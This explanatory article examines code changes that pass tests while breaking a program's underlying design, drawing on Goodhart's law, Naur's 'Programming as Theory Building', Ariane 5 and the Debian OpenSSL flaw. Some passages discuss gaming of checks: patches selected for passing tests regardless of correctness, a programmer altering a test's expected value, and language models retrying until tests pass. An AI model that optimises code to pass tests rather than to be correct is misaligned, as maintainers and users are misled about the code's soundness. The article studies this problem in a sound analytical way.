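# Code changes that pass the tests but break a system's underlying model

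## Tests, Goodhart's law and the theory of a program

A code change can pass every automated test and still break an assumption on which the rest of the program depends. The program usually keeps running and looks the same to most users. But the reasons its parts fit together no longer quite hold, and programmers who later rely on those reasons will make mistakes. Programmers have described this problem since at least the 1980s. It is also a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics about measures that become targets. Tests are used as an indirect measure of sound design, and they become a less reliable measure once passing them is the aim.

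### From edit to merge

Most software of any size has many authors, who share one body of program text, the codebase. They rarely edit it directly. GitHub's *About pull requests*, a help page from a widely used code-hosting site, describes the usual process. A programmer makes a branch, an isolated place to work, and edits the code there. The resulting set of edits is a patch. The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the patch to the main code and shows exactly which lines it would change. Automatic checks typically build the program, run its tests and scan the code for known kinds of flaw. Colleagues comment on particular lines, the author revises the patch, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges the pull request into the main code.

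A project can make parts of this route compulsory. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site can block a merge until a set number of reviewers have approved it, the designated owner of the affected code has approved it, or certain checks have passed. But a required check counts as satisfied if its result is "successful, skipped, or neutral", so a skipped check does not block the merge. Under the looser of two settings, the checks may run on a branch that lags behind the main code, so two patches that each pass alone can be incompatible once both are merged. Administrators are exempt unless the project decides otherwise.

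Human review checks different things from automatic tests. At Google, the tests check how a change behaves, and it is mostly people who judge whether the change suits the system. Google requires review for almost every change to its code and splits approval into three parts. One engineer confirms that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, and considers questions such as whether the team can maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language confirms that the code follows its conventions. Often one person gives all three approvals. Google's engineers say they value review more for checking that a change will still make sense as the codebase grows than for catching errors.

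### What a passing test establishes

Bender gives a very small example of a test in *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a book on how Google builds software. The test calls a calculator program's subtraction function with 2 and 5, and passes if the answer is −3. Hundreds or thousands of such tests make up a test suite, and a computer can run them all every time anyone changes the code.

Passing the test shows only that the function returned −3 for 2 and 5 on this occasion. A function that always returns −3 would also pass. Proving the function correct by testing alone would require trying every pair of inputs. In Java, the language of Bender's example, an ordinary integer has 32 bits, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take nearly 600 years.

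The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that he knew this was a little too strong. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. Even when the inputs are endless, passing tests prove the function right for the inputs tried. "Right" here means that the function's output matches the answer the test's author wrote down, which can itself be wrong.

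A second limit is how much of the program each test exercises. Bender recommends that roughly 80% of tests each check one small piece of code, 15% check how a few components work together, and 5% check the entire system. The small tests are fast, and when one fails it is easy to find out why. But they cannot verify interactions between components, such as an agreement between two systems built by different teams. Large programs depend heavily on such agreements, and most of the tests in the recommended suite cannot check them.

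Tests are still a useful measure. In 2005, the team behind Google's web server, which answers search queries, was struggling. At one point it had to withdraw more than 80% of its releases because they contained bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead made tests compulsory for all new code, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, even though the team was making more changes than ever. This is Google's own before-and-after account of a single team, and other things may have improved at the same time, but an effect that large is unlikely to be luck.

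Google's engineers drew a rule from such experience that anyone who wants a behaviour to survive should write a test for it. Bender explains that if another group's change to shared infrastructure passes all of a team's tests but breaks the team's product, the team has to repair the damage and add the missing tests. The rule is practical in a company where thousands of people edit the same code, but it gives very little protection to assumptions that have no tests.

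### Design assumptions, invariants and the underlying model

Suppose an online shop keeps a count of each product in its warehouse. Its programmers decided that only one function may change these counts. Every sale, return and delivery goes through this function, which records the product, quantity and reason in a stock log and then updates the count. The programmers' rule is a *design assumption*, which is something the rest of the code relies on being true, whether or not anyone has written it down. The accounting code relies on it when it adds up the log at the end of each month, and the recovery code relies on it when it rebuilds all the counts from the log after a crash.

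An *invariant* is a design assumption stated precisely enough that a person or a program could check it. In the shop, the following should hold for every product whenever no update is in progress:

count = opening stock + sum of all log entries for that product

where a delivery enters the log as a positive number and a sale as a negative one. The *underlying model* is the whole set of design assumptions that explains how the system works and why its parts fit together. For the shop's stock it comes down to the idea that the log is the record of what happened and the count is a convenient summary of it.

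Suppose the warehouse staff ask for a button to write off damaged goods. A programmer new to the shop adds a line that subtracts one from the count, and a test to check that pressing the button with ten lamps in stock leaves nine. The new test and all the older ones pass. But the log has no entry for the broken lamp, so after the next crash the recovery code restores the count to ten, and the shop sells a customer a lamp it does not have.

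### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a remark about central banks. In the early 1970s, many of them wanted to hold down inflation but could not control it directly. They looked for something they could control that moved with it, and settled on monetary aggregates, which measure the total money in an economy, such as cash plus certain bank deposits. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined how this went in Britain, where the authorities had changed their approach in 1971 and found the results "troublesome and at times unhappy". The 1984 text reprints a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies it as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law".

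Goodhart later recalled the law's background in a short account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country had chosen as its target the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Some drift was to be expected during an oil shock and a property crash, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates chosen as targets. This observation led to his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

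Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. Some later support comes from Andersen's 1985 comparison of several developed economies, reported in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Australian central bank. In each country, the monetary aggregate that the authorities targeted behaved differently from those they didn't. The untargeted aggregates are a rough control group because they went through the same oil shocks.

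The version of Goodhart's law most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, note that Strathern was following an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. They also retell the classic illustration, a Soviet cartoon from the 1950s that may be apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets an annual target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. The nail weighs what the factory says it weighs, so nobody has lied or broken an explicit rule.

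A test suite measures whether the tests pass. The goal is a program that does what its users need and whose underlying model still holds, so that the next change is possible too. As long as programmers aim at that goal, passing tests are also evidence about the parts of the program that the tests don't cover. A programmer who understands the shop's stock log will probably get the tested behaviour right and also respect the assumptions that no test covers, because both depend on the same understanding. If a programmer instead edits the code until the tests pass and then stops, the function still returns the right answers for the inputs tried, but the pass is no longer evidence about anything the tests leave out.

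Bender describes a similar problem in how teams judge their tests. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing, so tests that run 90 of 100 lines give 90% coverage. Teams often set a minimum of, say, 80%. Engineers soon treat that minimum as the goal and submit changes with 80% coverage and no more. They can also reach 80% easily with tests that run lines without checking the results. This is the pattern Goodhart noticed, though Bender cites only experience at Google and gives no figures.

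### Naur's compiler

The best-known account of what tests fail to measure comes from a keynote lecture that Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, gave in August 1984. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

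His chief example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can execute. Group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B needed one for a modestly extended version of the language, L + M, on a different computer. B decided to start from A's compiler and signed a contract with A for help. A provided the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

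During the design phase, B sent A its proposals for adding the extensions to review. In several major cases, A found that the proposals made no use of facilities for such purposes that were already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. B instead wanted to patch that structure with additions that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". A's members saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions that stayed entirely within the existing structure. Naur objects to what B's versions would have done to the rest of the compiler, and does not say that they would have failed to translate the extended language.

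With A's help, B got the compiler it wanted. In the following years, other programmers in B's organisation took over the compiler without guidance from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which a company sold and adapted to each customer's site. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

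These are two anecdotes without names or dates, though Naur says they come from his own experience or from people directly involved. He got the verdict on the compiler's later state from a member of the group that had designed it, who was not a neutral judge. Still, the compiler story rules out the easiest explanations, because B was highly motivated and had all the documentation, which covered the very facilities B overlooked.

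### What Naur means by a theory

Naur calls what A had and B lacked a theory, a term he takes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person can do something intelligently, such as fish or tell a joke, without being able to say much about it. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it, answer questions and argue about it. Having a theory also requires recognising where its general laws apply. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, sees that it applies to pendulums and planets, and recognises further cases of the same kind. Naur holds that rules cannot capture this sense of similarity, just as they cannot capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

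The theory of a program is the programmers' own grasp of its underlying model, and Naur names three abilities that come with it. The first is to explain which real-world activity each part of the program text corresponds to, and where in the text any relevant activity appears. The second is to explain why each part is the way it is. The programmer may cite design rules or estimates, but must always use their own judgement to decide that the rules apply. The third is to respond constructively to a request for a change, which depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. In the shop, a programmer with the theory would notice that a broken lamp is much like a sold one, because both leave stock for a reason. They would make the write-off button call the existing function with "damaged" as the reason, and the log would stay complete.

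Most of Naur's argument about decay follows from that third ability. People expect programs to be cheap to change because text is easy to edit. They don't expect this of buildings, which are expensive to alter, and owners often find it cheaper to demolish and rebuild. For Naur, editing was never the main cost of changing a program, because the hard part is working out how similar the new demand is to the existing solution, which only someone who has the theory can do.

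Naur says that there are usually many ways to make a given change, and that they may all be correct if one looks only at the program's text and behaviour. Some, however, extend the theory of the program naturally, while others are wholly inconsistent with it. Naur was not discussing test suites, but his point applies to them, because a test compares behaviour with expected behaviour and so cannot distinguish two changes that behave the same way on the inputs tried. On his view, even calling a program text "simple" means comparing it with other texts that would have done the same job, and those exist only in the mind of a programmer who understands the program. People without the theory therefore cannot tell whether a change fits it. They will sometimes choose one that doesn't, and the program's structure will deteriorate even though every feature works.

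Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls all changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, although it may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a student learns to play an instrument under a teacher. Naur says that reviving a dead program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

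The claim that no document can convey a theory is the most disputed part of the essay. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) maintains the opposite for coding agents (language models that read, edit and run code over many steps), and *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written prose conveys a theory very effectively. Naur's account of decay does not depend on this claim. It requires only that whoever makes the change lacks the theory, for whatever reason, as group B did even though it had been given every document.

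## How a change can pass every test and break a design assumption

Naur's compiler decayed over about ten years, and Naur only outlined the damage. A ledger with two entries is small enough to show every step of the same kind of damage.

### Two patches for one refund

A shop keeps each customer's account as a ledger, a list of entries that its programs may add to but never edit. The shop doesn't store balances, but calculates them when needed by adding up the entries. One customer's ledger holds +100 for money paid in on 3 March and −30 for a purchase on 20 March, so the balance is 70. On 8 April the shop owes this customer a refund of 10. A programmer writes a test to check that the balance after the refund is 80.

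One patch appends a third entry, +10. Another changes the purchase from −30 to −20. The first ledger totals 100 − 30 + 10 = 80 and the second totals 100 − 20 = 80, so both patches pass.

The second patch breaks a design assumption that is older than computers. Accountants correct a ledger only by adding entries to it. They don't use erasers, as Pat Helland puts it in the software engineering magazine ACM Queue. A company that finds a small error in last quarter's results includes the correction in this quarter's. Helland separates observed facts, such as a payment, from derived facts, such as a balance. The second patch gets the derived fact right by falsifying an observed one.

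Two other parts of the shop's system rely on the old entries staying unchanged. At the end of March the shop closed the month and sent the customer a statement that listed 100 in, 30 out and a closing balance of 70. After the second patch, anyone who recalculates March from the ledger gets 80. April opens at 80 and shows no refund. Accounting software often guards against this. In ERPNext, a business package, users cannot cancel a document in a closed period. Frappe's *Immutable Ledger in ERPNext* says they may need authorisation to reopen the period, or may have to post a reversal in the current one.

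The other part is a copy of the ledger that the shop's analysts use. To save time, the copying program stores the number of the last entry it read and fetches only later ones. It has already read entries 1 and 2. The first patch creates entry 3, so the copy picks up the +10 and reaches 80. The second patch creates no new entry, so the copy keeps its −30 and stays at 70. Confluent, a data-streaming company, offers a similar "incrementing" mode in a program that copies database tables. It warns that this mode cannot detect updates to existing rows and is only for data that never changes. Other modes would detect the edit by reading a modification time on each row or by reloading the whole table. Whoever set up the shop's copy chose the incrementing mode because the ledger's entries never change.

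Nothing crashes and no error appears. The customer's account page shows the right balance, 80, while the analysts keep using 70.

More tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose a tester tries every possible refund on that purchase, from 1 to 30. Editing the purchase raises the balance by the amount of the refund each time, just as appending an entry does, so both patches pass every test that checks only the current balance. Unlike the tester of the subtraction function, this one can try every input, but still misses the fault because the assumption is about the entries, which the tests don't check. Expressed as an invariant, the assumption is that after any change the old list must still be the beginning of the new one. A check that compared the lists before and after the refund would catch the second patch, but somebody has to know the assumption to write that check.

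### Programs that pass and programs that fit

T is the set of programs that pass the tests, and M is the set of programs that respect the underlying model. Four possible patches for the refund show that a program can be in only one of these sets, both or neither.

| Patch | Balance | In T (passes the test)? | In M (old entries intact)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append +10 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Edit −30 to −20 | 80 | Yes | No |
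| Append −10 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Edit −30 to −40 | 60 | No | No |

The programmer who appended −10 understood the ledger but got a sign wrong, and tests are good at catching that kind of mistake. A new test either shrinks T or leaves it unchanged. It helps protect the model only if it rejects a program outside M that the older tests accepted. Thirty more tests of the balance would not remove the edited ledger from T.

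Both sets are infinite, so comparing their sizes is of little use in judging the risk. The risk depends on how often the people or tools writing the patches produce one that is in T but outside M. A programmer who lacks the theory of the ledger, and thinks of it only as a way to calculate balances, may write such a patch about half the time, since both patches give the right balance.

### What happens when the author tries again

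Suppose that each attempt at a task is correct with probability *c*, wrong but passing with probability *w*, and failing with probability *f*, where the three add up to 1. "Correct" here means that the patch passes and also respects the underlying model. A patch that passes all its tests, correct or not, is a *plausible patch*. If a project merges every plausible patch, the share of its merged patches that are wrong is

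w / (c + w)

Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 attempted patches, 20 are correct and pass the tests (*c* = 0.2), 10 are wrong but pass (*w* = 0.1), and 70 fail (*f* = 0.7). The 30 that pass are merged, so a third of merged patches are wrong, even though only a tenth of attempts were wrong and passed.

An author whose patch fails usually tries again. Let the author make up to five attempts at each task and stop at the first pass. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt produces 10 wrong acceptances. The 70 tasks that failed get a second attempt, which adds 7 more, and the next three rounds add 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4. The total is about 28. After N attempts, the probability of having accepted a wrong patch is

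w / (c + w) × (1 − f^N)

and the following table gives the results per 100 tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | 34 | 17 | 49 |
| 5 | 55 | 28 | 17 |
| 10 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| No limit | 67 | 33 | 0 |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the matching formula for correct acceptances, with *c* in place of *w* in the numerator, and calls its limit the precision ceiling. In this example the ceiling is two-thirds, and more attempts cannot raise it. The number of correct patches rises from 20 to 55 with five attempts, but retrying also turns visible failures into wrong patches that nobody has noticed.

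The calculation assumes independence, meaning that every attempt has the same three probabilities, whatever the task and whatever happened on earlier attempts. Real attempts are not independent in this way. At one extreme, an author who submits the same patch every time gains nothing by retrying, and the wrong acceptances stay at 10 per 100. Iyengar measured how far one small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, departs from independence on a set of 128 mathematics problems. On average, it solves a problem 27% of the time, so if all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

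People repeat one another's mistakes too. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. This makes the system more reliable to the extent that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for that independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They found that programs by different people sometimes contained the same mistake, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). An unwritten assumption is a likely source of such shared mistakes, since no newcomer to the ledger is more likely to know it than any other.

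When tasks differ in difficulty, the share of accepted patches that are wrong can also rise with more attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *c* = 0.38, *w* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.6, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.02, *w* = 0.18 and *f* = 0.8. The averages are the same as before, so a single attempt still gives 20 correct patches and 10 wrong ones per 100 tasks. But five attempts now give about 47 correct and 33 wrong, which raises the wrong share from 33% to 41%. With no limit on attempts, it reaches 47.5%. The share rises because easy tasks tend to get an accepted patch early, usually a correct one, so the later attempts are mostly on hard tasks.

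Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern when language models retried short programming exercises until the tests passed. They assigned a value of 1 to each correct solution and a penalty to each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when the attempts carried no penalty. In the independent version of the calculation, retrying multiplies the gains and the losses by the same factor, so the best number of attempts is always either zero or unlimited. In the example with easy and hard tasks, and a penalty of 1, the best number is three.

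These exercises are small, self-contained functions. A solution counted as "wrong" if it failed a larger set of hidden tests, so the experiment did not directly test whether solutions broke design assumptions. Another result is slightly relevant to that question. Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules on naming, comments and length, which the tests did not check. The wrong but passing solutions followed these rules less often than the correct ones.

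### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the retry calculation, wrong patches get through because somebody keeps whatever passes, even though the author never tries to fool the tests. This is the simplest of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can see only an imperfect measure of it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. For code, the regulator is whoever decides what to merge, and the measure is the test result.

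In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves of equal width, an item that scores 2 points above average has a true value only 1 point above average, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The one-in-three share of wrong patches is an example. High scorers are still the best choice in this case, but that depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top scorers, those with the highest scores tend to be worse. A program that only stores the expected answers has a very large error in this sense, because it gets full marks but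 has no merit.

The *extremal* variant occurs when selection leads to conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, a team may have learned to trust its tests when a few people who knew the ledger wrote all the patches. If the team then generates thousands of candidate patches and keeps those that pass, it is trusting the tests in conditions where nobody has checked that they are reliable.

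In the *causal* variant, the regulator acts on the measure directly, or on something that links it to the goal. A teacher who alters grades changes the measure without teaching anyone. A programmer who changes the test's expected balance from 80 to 70 gets a pass without issuing a refund. The edit to the ledger can happen similarly, if the programmer starts from the required 80 and looks for a number to change. The balance is supposed to rise because the shop has recorded a refund, but the edit raises it without one.

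The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. A contractor whom the shop pays for each passing test is in the same position as the breeders. The contractor only has to care more about the payment than about the ledger, and need not wish the shop any harm.

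The regressional and extremal variants can occur without anyone deliberately trying to raise the score, because keeping only the changes that pass is enough. The causal variant requires someone to intervene, either because they misunderstand how the measure works or because they want to cheat. Only the adversarial variant requires another agent who optimises for something else. All four can produce the same edited entry, so you can't tell from the patch alone which one caused it.

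*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the first variant isn't Goodhart's law, because the law's name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, whereas regressional error simply follows from using an imperfect measure. The objection has some force for tests, since anyone who knows *c* and *w* can predict the one-in-three share, and it does not grow with retries as long as the attempts are independent. The growth on harder tasks is closer to what Goodhart noticed, because there the measure gets worse as people rely on it.

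### Ariane 5

A design assumption can also fail without any selection, when the code stays the same and its surroundings change. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traces the loss to one number in software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

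The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the instruments before launch and calculated a value called horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal speed the instruments sensed. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value grew too large, and the conversion caused an error that the code didn't handle.

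The engineers knew that conversions of this kind could fail. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, whose path during the first 40 seconds of flight kept horizontal bias safely below the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

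However, the reasoning did not fully support the conclusion. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables, and says the engineers had not fully understood which values horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The source code contained no direct reference to why this variable was left unprotected, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to find the assumption.

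The calculation served no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch crew could restart without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The board presumes this was because changing something that worked seemed unwise.

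A backup unit with identical hardware and software was running in parallel. It failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because the designers had random hardware faults in mind, and these rarely affect two units at once. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart under the strain.

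Testing missed the fault at two levels. Tests of the inertial system on its own rigorously covered environmental conditions such as those of a launch, but they left out Ariane 5's flight path because the partners had agreed to exclude it from the specification the tests followed. Simulations of complete flights included the path, but used software models in place of the real inertial units. The project had planned to connect the real units but dropped this in 1992, partly because it considered them fully tested already, and partly because the simulator could not match their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier testing, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket.

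So no test combined the real software with the new flight path. When investigators ran that combination after the accident, they reproduced the failure. The board recommended that the project review all its flight software, identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment supplies, and check each against the limits on that equipment's use.

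## Why such changes look reasonable to reviewers

The Ariane inquiry thought an outside reviewer was unlikely to find the fatal assumption, because nothing in the source code indicated it. Reviewers of ordinary patches face the same difficulty. A code-hosting site shows them the lines that changed, usually with a few unchanged lines on either side. For the shop's refund, they see one line change from −30 to −20, next to a new test that passes. The March statement and the analysts' copying program depend on the old entry, but nobody edited them, so they don't appear in the review, and the reviewer has to remember that they exist in order to object.

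### Debian's random numbers

In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a free operating system, asked other people about a patch before making it, and they missed what was wrong with it. The patch was to OpenSSL, a code library that many programs use for encryption. To make a secret key, OpenSSL needs numbers that nobody can guess. It collects unpredictable data, for example from the operating system's random source, mixes that data into a store called the entropy pool, and generates random bytes from the pool.

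One function adds data to the pool and another draws random bytes from it. Both contained the line `MD_Update(&m,buf,j)`, which mixes the contents of a block of memory into the pool. This line is essential in the adding function but optional in the drawing function. There, it mixes in whatever the caller's memory already held before the function writes random bytes to it, in case those contents are unpredictable too.

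Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors, warns when a program uses memory it has not yet written to. This is usually a bug, but OpenSSL does it on purpose, and Valgrind has no way to distinguish the two cases. The adding function could trigger the same warning because some callers passed it partly filled blocks of memory. Richard Kettlewell reported the problem on 19 April in a Debian bug report, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006).

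According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), the person who filed one of the original bug reports had a correct fix. But the Debian maintainer reasoned that, since several callers caused the warning, the fault must be in the adding function they all used. On 1 May the maintainer wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, quoted the two identical lines and proposed removing both. The maintainer admitted to having "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator, and guessed that the pool might receive less entropy.

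Two useful replies arrived within half a day. Someone with an OpenSSL address wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second person had compiled OpenSSL with an existing option for silencing such warnings and had seen none. But that option disables only the harmless line, the one in the drawing function. Removing that line was enough to stop the warnings, at least for the program tested, but the test gave no information about the effect of removing the other line.

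The maintainer removed both. Debian marked the bug report as fixed on 14 May. The later security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006.

After the change, the adding function no longer added anything to the pool, but it still raised OpenSSL's running estimate of how much entropy the pool held. OpenSSL automatically checks this estimate and doesn't supply random bytes if it is too low. The check kept passing even though the pool no longer held enough entropy.

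The only unpredictable input left was the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that the operating system gives each running program. According to the Debian Wiki, this allowed 32,767 different streams of random numbers on each of three processor families. Ordinary PCs could therefore generate only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size. An attacker testing ten keys a second could try them all in less than an hour.

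Users had no reason to suspect a fault, since the keys worked and the programs ran normally. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it. The bytes from any single run looked random, but another computer might well produce the same ones. Even making thousands of keys on one machine might not have exposed the fault, because Linux normally assigns process IDs in order and reuses one only after going through the rest. If process IDs were evenly spread, a tester who made one key on each of 214 computers would have had an even chance of finding two the same, but nobody would think of running that test without already suspecting the fault.

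Cox also points out that an extra precaution helped hide the mistake. OpenSSL mixed in the process ID every time a program asked for random bytes, which added very little security. Without the process ID, every affected computer would have generated the same key, and someone would probably have noticed long before the package reached a stable Debian release.

Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months after the first vulnerable version, and credited Luciano Bello with the discovery. A chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article suggests Bello found it by accident, when a project that needed many prime numbers kept producing duplicates. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by someone who found the flaw nearly a year before the announcement and didn't report it.

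By then, the damage had spread well beyond Debian. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains that a user might have made a key on a Debian machine and copied its public half to a server running something else. An attacker could then guess the private half and log in to that server, even though it had never run the faulty code. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day after the announcement for *When Private Keys are Public* (2009). They found that 751 of the servers had vulnerable certificates, which the owners were extremely slow to replace.

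Cox blames the process more than the people, and thinks a proper review, with the old and new files side by side, would probably have exposed the mistake. Tim Hudson's experience is some evidence against this. Hudson, who had handled vulnerability reports for RSA's security software, read the patch after the announcement, knowing it contained a disastrous error. He admits in *The actual change* (Hudson, 2008) that he missed the significance of the context on first reading. He had to look more closely at the whole file to see that the two identical lines did completely different jobs. A reviewer who expects a routine clean-up is much more likely to miss this than an expert who knows something is wrong.

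### A block of code that moved

Reviewers also rely on their experience of the mistakes people make. When programmers move a block of code to another file, they usually cut and paste it, so the text stays the same. The likely mistakes are in how the block connects to the new file, such as a missing import or a name that means something else there, so a sensible reviewer checks for those. A language model may instead write the block out again, and any word in it can change.

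Bruce Schneier's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) summarises a case in which human review missed such a change. In 2025, a language model was reorganising code for the team behind Sketch, a coding tool, and changed a `break` to a `continue` while moving code between files. `break` leaves a loop, a set of instructions that the computer repeats, while `continue` starts the next round. The original code recorded an error and stopped, but the new version recorded the error and tried again without end, and the system crashed.

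A standard diff makes this kind of mistake hard to see. It shows a moved block as deleted lines in one file and added lines in another, and a reviewer who assumes the two are the same sees no reason to read them. Checking that assumption requires a word-by-word comparison, which computers do far more reliably than people. A commenter on Schneier's post says that the tool's developers responded by letting the model copy and paste.

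Unlike Debian's fault, this one would have been easy to test for, because a test that deliberately caused the error would have shown the loop running forever. But review missed both faults for a similar reason. The people who looked at each change had a believable explanation of what it did, that it silenced a false alarm or moved some code, and most of what they could see fit that explanation.

### What reviewers find

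Research is mixed on whether human reviewers can be expected to do better. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft through interviews, surveys and reviewers' comments. Managers and programmers most often gave finding defects as the reason for code review, but fewer of the comments were about defects than this would suggest. Reviewers mainly struggled to understand the change, including why its author had made it and how it related to other code. A reviewer who already knows the affected files has a large advantage, which fits Naur's view that only people with the theory of a program can judge whether a change suits it.

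*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to GitButler, a program for managing code changes. GitButler was fetching the user's name and email address again for every branch it displayed. The coding agent Copilot wrote a service that stored these details for 30 seconds, and a test that two requests caused only one fetch. The patch changed 188 lines in five files, not counting tests. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes, explaining that "the query system has caching built in". In Naur's compiler example, group A objected to group B's proposals for the same reason. A reviewer who didn't know about the query system would have seen a reasonable solution to a real problem.

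Human review catches some defects that a test suite misses. The best evidence for this is *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), which classified the defects that reviewers found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About three-quarters of the defects didn't affect the software's visible behaviour, so tests of behaviour could not have found them. They concerned maintainability, meaning how easily somebody could understand and change the code later.

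But this three-quarters is a share of what the reviewers found, and it doesn't measure how much they missed. Maintainability is also a broad category that includes confusing names and poor comments, which a reviewer can spot in the changed lines without knowing the rest of the program. Reviewers could be very good at finding these and still approve the edited ledger entry, which is short and clearly written. The study does show that reviewers pay attention to more than behaviour, and the GitButler maintainer is an example of what they can do with that attention when they know the system.

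### More pull requests for each reviewer

That kind of review takes time, and coding tools now produce patches faster than companies add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

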